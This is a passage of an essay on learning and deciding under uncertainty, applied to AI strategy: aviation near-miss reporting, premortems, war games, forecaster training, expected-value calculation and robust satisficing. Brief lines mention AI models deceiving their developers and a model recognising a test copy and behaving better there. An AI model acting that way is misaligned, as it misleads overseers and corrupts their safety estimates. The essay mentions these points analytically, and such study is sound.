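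Some reassurance can be reasonable. Sandman, in *Warning, or False Alarm?*, explains that a near miss is a clear warning to someone who knows how often such events turn into accidents, but that without this ratio it may be a false alarm. Suppose an airport has had 20 close calls and no collision. An official initially thinks it equally likely that one close call in ten ends in a collision, or only one in 1,000. These are the chances of getting through all 20 safely:

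0.9²⁰ = 12% and 0.999²⁰ = 98%

She can feel somewhat safer, because she should now put the chance that the ratio is one in ten at about 11%, down from 50%. But she should not stop worrying, because if another 100 close calls follow, the chance of at least one collision among them is still about 20%.

### Aviation's reporting system

In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed on approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilot had misunderstood an ambiguous reply from air traffic control. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, another airline had warned its own pilots about a similar near miss but had not told anyone else. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began after this crash.

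NASA manages the system, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it. Reporting is voluntary, and staff remove the names of people and airlines. Tamuz explains that a pilot who reports her own unintentional violation may still face some penalty from the FAA but will not have her licence suspended. Protecting people who report matters for learning as well as for honesty. Pilots' reports and experiments with students in a flight simulator suggest that people learn more from a close call if they think about what they could have done better, and less if they must answer to their superiors for it.

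Retired pilots and controllers read the reports and look for patterns that no single airline could see. They found, for example, that drinking coffee in the cockpit could be a lethal distraction, which led to rules against such distractions. But the number of reports rises and falls with people's reasons for reporting, so it is not a reliable measure of flight safety. Johnson observes in *Motivations for Incident Reporting* that reports often only remind operators of hazards they already understand but find hard to avoid.

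A narrow definition can also hide a danger. Tamuz describes a near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport that controllers did not report because it did not fit the formal definition of an error. When two aircraft came too close, the FAA might file the event as a controller's error or a pilot's deviation, depending on whom it held responsible. It kept the two kinds of record in separate databases, which made common causes harder to find.

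ASRS also cannot change anything itself. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. Their warning did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

Something similar happened in Washington, where an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found thousands of earlier occasions when airplanes and helicopters had come too close there. Claims Journal's *'Systemic' Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that a working group formed after a near miss in 2013 had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route. The FAA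 did neither, so the route remained in place even though some people had drawn the right lesson from the feedback more than a decade before the crash.

AOPA credits ASRS with a hugely positive effect on safety and points to a 65% fall in the rate of fatal accidents, but aircraft and training have also improved. A study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, as described by Georgetown University, offers better evidence on whether learning from near misses makes flying safer. It compared the records of 64 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without clear warning signs. Near misses can therefore improve performance on later flights, which closely resemble earlier ones. These records don't show whether an organisation that learns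 well from near misses also makes better decisions about a new technology.

AI companies have fewer reports of close calls to learn from. The public AI Incident Database relies largely on press reports, so it contains few close calls that a company noticed and stopped internally. California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Its definition of these incidents mostly covers serious harm, though it also includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Neither system gives engineers the partial protection that ASRS gives pilots who admit a mistake. An engineer whose monitoring software blocks a dangerous action by an AI agent may reasonably decide that there is nothing to report.

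Unlike an airline, an AI laboratory can follow up a close call by putting the same model back into a copy of the same situation 1,000 times and counting how often the episode ends badly. If none of the runs ends badly, the chance of a bad ending is probably below 0.3%, because a higher chance would produce no bad endings less than 5% of the time. The count gives the laboratory the ratio that Sandman considers necessary. The estimate will be too low if the model recognises the copy as a test and behaves better there. The method also covers only what the model does, so a laboratory can't use it to rerun a rival's response to its latest release.

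The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) argues that organisations can learn without waiting for unwanted events, because slow changes and weak signals show up in everyday work. This advice suits laboratories, which have records of a huge number of ordinary tasks, but it is less useful to an advocate who has worked on only three laws.

### Imagining that a plan has failed

A premortem applies simulated experience to a plan that nobody has carried out yet. Klein, who studied the fire commanders, described the method in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has failed completely. Each writes down reasons for the failure, and the team uses the lists to strengthen the plan. People who would hesitate to criticise a colleague's plan can do so without seeming disloyal, because everyone has to find something wrong.

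Klein supported the method with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event had already happened made people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The study supports the method less than this suggests, because it examined the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. It also found that the benefit came from treating the outcome as certain, rather than from looking back from the future.

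In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem more directly. They asked 178 people to use different methods to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other methods, which included listing its advantages and disadvantages. This is useful if people are overconfident, as they often are about their own plans. But lower confidence does not necessarily mean better judgement, and a premortem could lead a foundation to reject a good grant. A team that has just listed 20 ways to fail may also overestimate the chance of failure, as Tetlock's experts gave too much probability to their scenarios for Canada.

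A premortem therefore produces more objections. These studies did not follow projects to see whether teams that used one succeeded more often. It is still worth an hour before a large decision. Before anyone commits to the plan, a team can write down which objections would change it, then act on those without deciding exactly how likely each one is.

### War games and tabletop exercises

In a war game, people play the parties to a conflict and respond to one another's moves. In a tabletop exercise, which is usually simpler, officials talk through what they would do in an imagined emergency. Both can reveal reactions that a person planning alone would miss.

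In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared role-playing with other ways of predicting what people would decide. He used six real conflicts, disguised so that participants would not recognise them. Some participants read a description and predicted the outcome. Others acted out the conflict, and Green treated the decision they reached as a forecast.

| Method | People taking part | Correct forecasts |
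|---|---|---|
| Reading the description | 290 | 28% |
| Game theorists' predictions | 21 | 37% |
| Acting out the conflict | 933 | 64% |

This is strong evidence that role-playing can help people predict how a conflict will end, at least when they know who the parties are and what they want. But six conflicts are a small sample, and participants chose from a list of possible decisions that included the real one. Nobody has such a list for a dispute between AI companies in 2035. Green measured how accurate the forecasts were, not whether the players became better forecasters or negotiators afterwards.

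The best-known exercise about AI strategy is *Intelligence Rising*, in which players lead governments and companies developing advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. Facilitators repeatedly saw players fall into races, and came to think that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. These are the facilitators' observations, and there are no real outcomes to compare them with.

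The 43 games are also not fully independent, because the same people designed them. If the designers assume that a company which slows down will quickly lose its lead, players will learn that slowing down is costly, and playing more games will strengthen that belief. A player can become very good at the game without learning anything true about AI companies. Running the game under several sets of rules, written by people who disagree, would at least show which lessons depend on the designers' assumptions.

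Rehearsals are more dependable for finding gaps in an organisation's preparations. In 2019 American officials held an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. Their draft report that October described confusion over which agency was in charge and problems in getting medical supplies. COVID-19 exposed many of the same weaknesses within months. The exercise had correctly identified existing problems, but as with the helicopter route, identifying them was not enough to get them fixed. A laboratory and a regulator could rehearse the theft of a model and find out in an afternoon whether either knows whom to call. They could then check a month later whether any gaps they found had been fixed.

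### Training forecasters

Forecasting has much better evidence, because researchers can randomly assign people to training and score the results. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which university teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how the project recruited thousands of volunteers and gave some of them about an hour of training.

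The training covered how to revise a forecast as evidence comes in, when to average several estimates, and how to avoid common biases. It also taught people to start from a comparison class. For example, someone asked whether a particular government will fall this year should first find out how often similar governments fall. In the first year, the researchers tried separate courses on probability and on building scenarios, and merged them after finding that both worked about equally well. Trained forecasters had lower average errors than untrained ones every year:

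| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability course | 119 | 152 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario course | 113 | 152 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 205 | 194 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 97 | 116 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 102 | 7% |

The project added up the squared error for every possible answer, so on a yes-or-no question its score is twice the one Tetlock used for nuclear weapons. Someone who always gives her preferred answer a probability *c*, and is right that often, has an average score of

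2*c*(1 − *c*)

At 80% this is 0.32, and reducing it by 10% would take her to about 83%. That gain is modest on any one question but large for an hour's training.

The researchers counted only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, which weakens the comparison. If training affected who kept going, the two groups may have differed in other ways by the end. But the advantage appeared in four separate years, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

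Forecasters who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, even though they had received scores on a year of forecasts. Those who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, perhaps because they revised their answers as news came in, or because keener people were better forecasters anyway. Forecasts also tended to be more accurate when their explanations mentioned a comparison class. But the forecasters chose which principles to mention, so this correlation doesn't prove that using comparison classes improved accuracy.

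The tournament had new questions each year, so its results show that the gain carries over to similar tasks. Most questions had answers within a year. Kokotajlo accepts that the results are not direct evidence about long-range questions on AI, but he thinks the methods look like general skills for finding the truth. He notes that people who did well on some geopolitical questions tended to do well on quite different ones. This is a reasonable argument for learning the methods, but all those questions were short-term, and in the 2022 tournament there was almost no link between short-run accuracy and views about long-run risks.

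Comparison classes may also work less well where AI changes the process that produced the past cases. For example, people solved one Millennium Prize problem in 25 years, but they worked without capable AI. An AI strategist who has taken the training should still look for a comparison class, and then ask what would make it out of date.

### Practising on unfamiliar problems

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) that people working on AI alignment seldom find out whether they are thinking well. He suggests that they create feedback deliberately by practising on confusing, unfamiliar problems with known answers, and studying which habits of thought would have led them to those answers sooner.

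One exercise uses *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles about everyday physics. The solver takes as long as she likes, aims to be 95% sure of her answer, and only then looks it up. In another, she plays *Baba Is You*, a computer game in which players rearrange the rules, but she must write out a full solution to a level before making a move. She can't rely on trial and error, so the exercise resembles a decision she has to get right the first time, except that she learns the result the same day.

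The exercises do give quick, clear feedback about confidence. Suppose an advocate answers 20 puzzles, is 95% sure each time, and gets four wrong. Someone who was right 95% of the time would miss four or more in fewer than 2% of such sets, so she is probably overconfident. She would need decades to learn this from her few big decisions.

Arnold has described the results from his own experience and his impressions of workshops, but he has not published a comparison with people who spent the same hours on something else. People probably get better at these puzzles with practice. It is less clear whether this helps them with a different kind of puzzle, and older research gives reason for caution. In 1980 Gick and Holyoak gave people a medical problem that about one in ten normally solved. When people had first read a military story with the same underlying solution, about three in ten solved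 it. Once the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters did. People often fail to use what they know in a new setting unless someone tells them it applies, and an AI strategist has nobody to tell her.

Arnold could reply that people should move between several kinds of problem so that they practise noticing such connections. Researchers could test this by assigning people at random to a month of his exercises or a month of ordinary study, then giving both groups problems of a kind neither had seen. A good result would make it more plausible that the exercises improve decisions about AI laws or laboratories, though it would not prove it, and a bad result would save people a lot of time. Meanwhile, someone who finds that she is right about only 80% of the puzzles she felt 95% sure of has a reason to be more careful when she feels equally sure about an AI law. She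 may be better or worse calibrated about laws than about physics, but she has no quicker way than the puzzles to check whether she is overconfident.

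## Does the lack of feedback favour calculation over simple rules?

An advocate deciding whether to back an AI law cannot rely much on practice or on tested rules. She could calculate instead, but she would still need to get her probabilities from somewhere.

### The argument against borrowed rules

The case against relying on the success of heuristics elsewhere has three premises and a conclusion:

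1. The record of a heuristic justifies trust only if people have learned it through practice with feedback or tested it on past cases.
2. A good record with one kind of decision supports using the heuristic for another kind only if the two are alike in the ways that made it work.
3. Many AI strategy decisions offer little feedback and few comparable cases, and it is unclear whether they are like the decisions where heuristics have done well.
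4. Therefore, the success of heuristics elsewhere gives little support for relying on them in those AI strategy decisions.

Learning or testing a heuristic from past results requires feedback, but a good argument can also support a heuristic. One example is the rule "finish the safety tests before publishing a model's weights". A company cannot recall published weights, so nobody needs to study hundreds of past releases to see why testing first makes sense. However, this argument does not establish how long to test, and sensible arguments can be wrong, like the one that roads with low speed limits should have fewer accidents.

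How similar two kinds of decision must be for a rule to carry over from one to the other depends on the rule. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, would buy only companies with at most 75 employees, of whom at least 75% were engineers. Thorstad's *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* describes this rule and notes that a restaurant chain might not want so many engineers. Other rules apply much more widely, such as taking the first option that is good enough, which a person can do whether she is choosing an apple or a flat. But a rule that can be applied to a new decision won't necessarily work there.

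The premise that AI strategy lacks feedback is only partly true of decisions that bring some early results, such as releasing a model or making a grant. With a new AI law, officials may know from experience with other laws how companies respond to fines, or how long a new agency takes to hire staff. But they lack experience of how such a law changes the chance of a serious accident, which is usually the reason for passing it.

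So the argument holds for the effects that matter most and for many of the biggest decisions. It removes one reason for trusting heuristics in AI strategy, but it does not show that they do badly there or that anything else does better.

### From individuals to institutions

Much of the research on widely applicable heuristics is about individuals, but laboratories, foundations and governments make many of the decisions in AI strategy. Thorstad gives four reasons why a heuristic that suits a person may not suit an institution.

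Individuals sometimes use a heuristic because they cannot manage anything more complicated. An institution can hire analysts, build models and pay for research that reduces its uncertainty before it decides. Institutions also tend to face higher stakes. A shopper can reasonably take the first ripe, unblemished apple because a slightly better one would not be worth an hour's search, but Thorstad points out that this is not obviously a good way to buy an apple orchard.

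Institutions also usually decide as a group. Unlike the shopper, who knows what she would accept, the members of a board may disagree about how much of each quality is enough, or even which qualities should count. Finally, evolution has shaped people's heuristics over millions of years, while an institution has only what it has learned. This difference probably matters least for AI strategy, because evolution did not prepare individuals for decisions about AI either. For example, a founder's confident manner may impress a grant-maker for reasons unrelated to whether the founder would run a careful laboratory.

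These are good reasons for a government not to choose a rule just because it is quick, but they do not show that a complex model will be accurate. Thorstad accepts that less-is-more effects can make heuristics appropriate even when the stakes are high. He also notes that institutions are prone to groupthink, so adding people to a decision does not always add independent judgement.

### What calculation needs

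Kahneman and Klein list five conditions for building and using an algorithm, and they consider them stringent. Lending meets them fairly well, but an attempt to predict the effects of AI laws would not:

| Condition | Predicting loan defaults | Predicting the effects of an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of variables is adequate | Lenders know many facts that have mattered before | People disagree about which features of a law matter |
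| An outcome that people can measure reliably | The borrower repays or defaults | Nobody can observe the accidents a law prevented |
| A body of similar cases | Many thousands of loans | A handful of laws, most of them recent |
| Benefits that justify the cost | Yes, for a lender with many customers | Perhaps, because the stakes are high |
| Little chance that change will make the algorithm obsolete | Usually, though a slump can change who repays | No, because AI and the law both change within a few years |

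An algorithm in this sense can be as simple as a scorecard with five questions. The scorecard has to meet the same conditions as a formula with 50 variables, so the table gives equal reason to doubt that anyone could test a simple rule or fit a complex model. Kahneman and Klein add that people must keep supervising an algorithm in case conditions change, and that they tend to become less vigilant once it makes the decisions. A foundation that relies on a spreadsheet for its decisions may stop checking whether the spreadsheet is out of date.

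Someone can calculate an expected value without past cases by using her best guesses. The philosopher John Broome recommends this for climate policy. Thorstad and Mogensen quote his advice to keep to expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values". Even if the theory is sound, the result depends on the guesses.

Suppose a foundation thinks a new AI laboratory has a 10% chance of making the whole industry safer, which it values at 100, and an 8% chance of speeding up a dangerous race, which it values at −100. The expected value of a grant is

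0.10 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 = 2

so the foundation should make the grant. If the chance of speeding up the race is really 12%, the expected value is −2 and it should refuse. To estimate a probability near 10% to within four percentage points, the foundation would need to know the effects of about 200 similar laboratories. It has nothing like that many, and nobody has measured the effects of the few that exist.

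The calculation is still worth five minutes, because the foundation learns that its decision depends on two numbers it can hardly tell apart. The calculation would be more useful if the chance of speeding up the race were about 1%. The expected value would then be 9, and the decision would still be right even if the danger were several times greater than estimated.

The problem is worse when the stakes are enormous and the probabilities tiny. Thorstad and Mogensen imagine that getting up early has a one in 10¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe that would end humanity's future. An expected-value calculation would then favour getting up early, unless staying in bed had a one in 10¹⁴ chance of preventing a similar catastrophe. People cannot tell such probabilities apart, so their decision would depend on which number they arbitrarily chose.

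### Models that nobody can check

A more detailed model does not solve this problem if nobody can check it. Thorstad and Mogensen give the example of predicting how many miles a car will last. The make and design of the car are useful, but adding the driver's weight is likely to make the predictions worse. An analyst can discover this mistake by testing the model on cars outside the data used to build it. She cannot test a model of humanity's next thousand years this way, so she cannot find out which variables to remove.

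Such a model also tends to need more assumptions. To estimate how bad human extinction would be, for example, someone might estimate how many people would otherwise have lived. The estimate could depend on the speed of future spacecraft, the number of nearby planets, and a formula relating these to population. Each step may look reasonable, but there is little data for choosing between formulas.

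Even so, Thorstad and Mogensen recommend detailed long-run models for the donor with a billion dollars. They recommend that a donor with $500 leave the decision to a larger organisation if possible, or otherwise gather a little evidence and use a much simpler model. Cost is part of the reason. Spending $1 million on research would make no sense for the smaller donor, but it would pay for itself for the billionaire if it made the remaining $999 million just over 0.1% more effective.

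This is a good reason for the billionaire to investigate, but not for her to trust the results. Money can buy better evidence about the next few years, but not observations of the next century. Thorstad and Mogensen say only that donors with large resources can "probably do better" with detailed models. They base this recommendation on examples of behaviour that seem clearly sensible to them and on reasons that would explain those examples, not on a test in which detailed models performed better.

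### Checking a calculation in parts

A defender of calculation can reply that nobody has to test the whole model at once. Suppose the advocate writes the benefit of campaigning for a bill as

chance that her campaign gets it passed × chance that companies comply × fall in the risk of disaster if they do

She can estimate the first number from past campaigns, and inspectors may be able to estimate the second from similar laws. If these are 5% and 80%, their product is 4%. Nobody can check the third number. If reasonable people put it anywhere between a fall of two percentage points and a rise of one, her campaign could reduce the risk by 0.08 points or increase it by 0.04. She can't find out whether it reduces or increases the risk by improving her estimates of the first two numbers.

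But those estimates could help her choose between two bills with the same requirements. If her campaign has a 2% chance of getting a second bill passed and companies would comply with it 90% of the time, the product is 1.8%, less than half that of the first bill. The number that nobody can check is the same for both bills, so it doesn't affect which campaign would have the larger effect. She only has to know whether the requirements do more good than harm, because if they do more harm, she should campaign for neither bill.

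*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) describes a climate study from 2000 by Robalino and Lempert that combined known and disputed numbers in this way. The study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and a policy that used both. Robalino and Lempert could use data to fix some values in their model, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, but could only give a range for others. They used a computer search to pick 1,611 combinations of values and looked at how each policy performed. The combined policy performed best if severe climate damage and departures from textbook economic assumptions about learning and the benefits of large-scale production were both at least moderately likely.

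Robalino and Lempert showed that those two probabilities were the ones worth arguing about, and they did not need to settle either value to do so. An AI strategist could do something similar, but she could fix fewer numbers. If nearly everything in her model can vary widely, each option will be best for some set of values, and she will learn little. Splitting a question into more pieces can also mislead, as it did in Tetlock's exercise on the future of Canada.

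Simple rules also depend on the disputed number. Whoever follows the rule "support open models" has already decided that publishing weights does more good than harm, for example because more researchers can study the models. Someone who worries mainly about misuse would reverse the rule. A person who calculates at least has to write down both the good and the harm, so others can see where they disagree. This is an advantage of calculation, even when it cannot resolve the disagreement.

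### Rules with a long history in ordinary life

People have tested some rules informally, in far more cases than any bank has on file. Most adults have seen what happens when a lie comes out at work or in a family, and many have concluded that honesty is usually the better policy. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because successful lies stay hidden. But there is a plausible explanation of why the rule works. People who deal with each other repeatedly need to rely on what they are told, and lost trust takes a long time to regain.

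The explanation helps show where the rule carries over to AI strategy. A laboratory that hides a bad test result from a regulator is in a familiar situation, since it will need the regulator's trust again and an employee may reveal the truth. The related rule "share what you know" is much less clearly right for a laboratory that has discovered how to make something dangerous, because ordinary life provides few cases in which telling everyone the truth could put thousands of people at risk.

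Anthony DiGiovanni writes about how to act when one is unaware of many possible consequences. In *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, he is sympathetic to everyday intuitions about doing good but urges caution about extending them beyond fairly ordinary cases, especially to work on the long-term future. This is a fair warning to anyone who claims that honesty will make the distant future better. It does not apply to someone who tells the regulator the truth because she thinks she owes it to him. Her reason does not depend on the long-term results, so a lack of feedback about them does not weaken it.

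*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, defends a different rule: prefer simple, well-supported arguments to fragile ones about enormous effects. The idea is that most choices have fairly small effects, so it should take strong evidence to convince anyone that a particular choice has a huge one. The café formula can illustrate this. If the expected effect is zero before one sees any evidence, the best estimate is

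estimate × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the effects of choices in general and *E* is the variance of the error in the estimate. Suppose the effects of choices typically vary by about 10 units, so *V* is 100. One charity has a well-measured benefit of 20, with a typical error of 5. The formula reduces it to 16. Another has a speculative benefit of 1,000, with a typical error of 1,000, and the formula reduces it to 0.1. The donor should choose the first charity and can more or less ignore the second.

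However, the result depends heavily on *V*. If effects typically vary by 1,000 units, the speculative benefit is worth 500 and the second charity is clearly better. The essay assumes that *V* is small, roughly what one person's life could gain or lose, and defends this partly by arguing that it allows people to make decisions. A small *V* is reasonable for a choice picked at random, but people work on AI strategy because they believe its decisions are unusually important. *V* may therefore need to be larger for those decisions, though nobody has the long-run results that would settle the matter.

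### Seeking a result that is good enough

People who advise governments on very long-term projects use the term "deep uncertainty" for such situations, where nobody can settle the possible outcomes, their probabilities or their values with confidence. Thorstad gives the example of London's flood defences, which engineers wanted to last for a century. The city might flood if they built the wall along the Thames too low, but building it too high would waste billions of pounds. Climate models could not reliably predict the local water level in 2100.

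One response is robust satisficing, which means deciding what result would be good enough and then looking for the option that achieves it under the widest range of circumstances. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as an alternative to maximising expected value when uncertainty is so severe that trying to maximise may be self-deceptive.

Suppose a foundation is choosing between two plans for making AI safer. Plan A is a large research programme on today's methods of building AI. Plan B trains people in more general skills. In scenarios 1 and 2, companies keep using today's methods, and in scenarios 3 and 4, they switch to something new. The foundation scores the results like this:

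| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan B | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 |

If the scenarios have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, Plan A has an expected value of 80 and Plan B has an expected value of 47.5. If the probabilities are reversed, Plan A's expected value falls to 20, while Plan B's is still 47.5. The calculation does not require exact probabilities, because Plan A is better if the chance that today's methods last is above 50% and Plan B is better if it is below 45%. But informed people could easily disagree about which of these ranges the chance falls in.

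Robust satisficing lets the foundation avoid that argument. If a score of 40 is good enough, Plan B succeeds in all four scenarios and Plan A in only two. As Mogensen and Thorstad put it, the worry about relying on a best guess is that a plan that is best on that guess may be terrible on other probabilities the evidence doesn't rule out. This is true of Plan A but not Plan B.

But if the foundation needs a score of 60, Plan B never succeeds and Plan A succeeds in two scenarios. If it needs only 50, each plan succeeds in two. The choice therefore depends on the threshold, and the foundation has had no feedback to help it set one. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on this in the work of the method's developers, and presume that users have to set their own threshold.

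Some decisions come with a natural threshold. A traveller who needs £40 for the last train home has no reason to take a gamble that leaves her with either £100 or nothing. A city can decide what yearly chance of flooding it will accept and compare that with the chances people accept elsewhere. A foundation's board has no such standard for judging whether a score of 40 on "making AI safer" is enough, and Thorstad expects groups to have trouble agreeing on this kind of question.

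They also have to decide whether to judge the plans by results or by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan in the same scenario. Analysts who use this approach often look at regret. Plan A's regrets are 0, 0, 45 and 50, while Plan B's are 50, 55, 0 and 0. If the foundation accepts a regret of up to 50, Plan A is good enough in every scenario, but Plan B fails in scenario 2. So the same scores can favour either plan, depending on which measure the foundation uses.

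Counting scenarios may also reintroduce probabilities. With a threshold of 50, the plans tie at two scenarios each. If an analyst then splits scenario 2 into three versions with the same scores, Plan A succeeds in four of the six scenarios and Plan B in only two, although nothing about the world has changed. By counting each scenario once, the foundation acts as if they were all equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection is hard to answer when people count possible futures. They think there is a better answer when people compare several sets of probabilities instead, as long as nobody assumes that one of the sets must be the true one.

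Counting the cases where a plan is good enough, rather than those where it is best, helps to stop similar plans from splitting the count. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the choice to an election in which 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If two slightly different mixtures are on the ballot and the 60% divide evenly between them, each gets 30% and the tax wins. If voters can approve of as many policies as they like, the mixtures are likely to regain that support. In the same way, a strategist who counts the cases where each plan is best may reject a good plan only because she has thought of two versions of it.

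Thorstad regards robust satisficing as itself a heuristic, because its users leave out much of the available information and do not work out exactly how good or bad each result would be. To support trusting it, Thorstad points to the settings where people developed such methods. The oil company Shell, for example, used a few detailed scenarios to plan long-term investments when it could not predict oil prices or politics. But as Mogensen and Thorstad write, nobody can yet observe the long-run effects of policies chosen by robust satisficing. The failure of other methods under deep uncertainty does not show that this one succeeds. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for it has to rest mainly on whether its principles seem reasonable.

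Thorstad distinguishes the best decision from the best way of reaching it, in reply to the objection that people should simply maximise expected value. A parent who calculated the expected value of every kindness to her children would probably be a worse parent, even by the standard of expected value. Similarly, a government might make better decisions by looking for robust plans than by inventing probabilities. He adds that reputable consultants often refuse to build a full probability model when uncertainty is this deep. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks calculation must be best by definition, but it doesn't show that looking for robust plans leads to better decisions about AI. The evidence for that is as thin as the evidence for calculation.

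The method may be most useful for finding new options. In robust decision-making, developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, analysts look at where each plan fails, use those failures to design a better plan, and repeat the comparison. The foundation might come up with Plan C, which starts with general training and moves money into research if today's methods seem likely to last. If Plan C scores 80, 80, 40 and 40, it does as well as Plan B at a threshold of 40 and as well as Plan A at a threshold of 60, so the board no longer has to choose between those thresholds. But Plan C works only if somebody can tell early enough whether today's methods will last.
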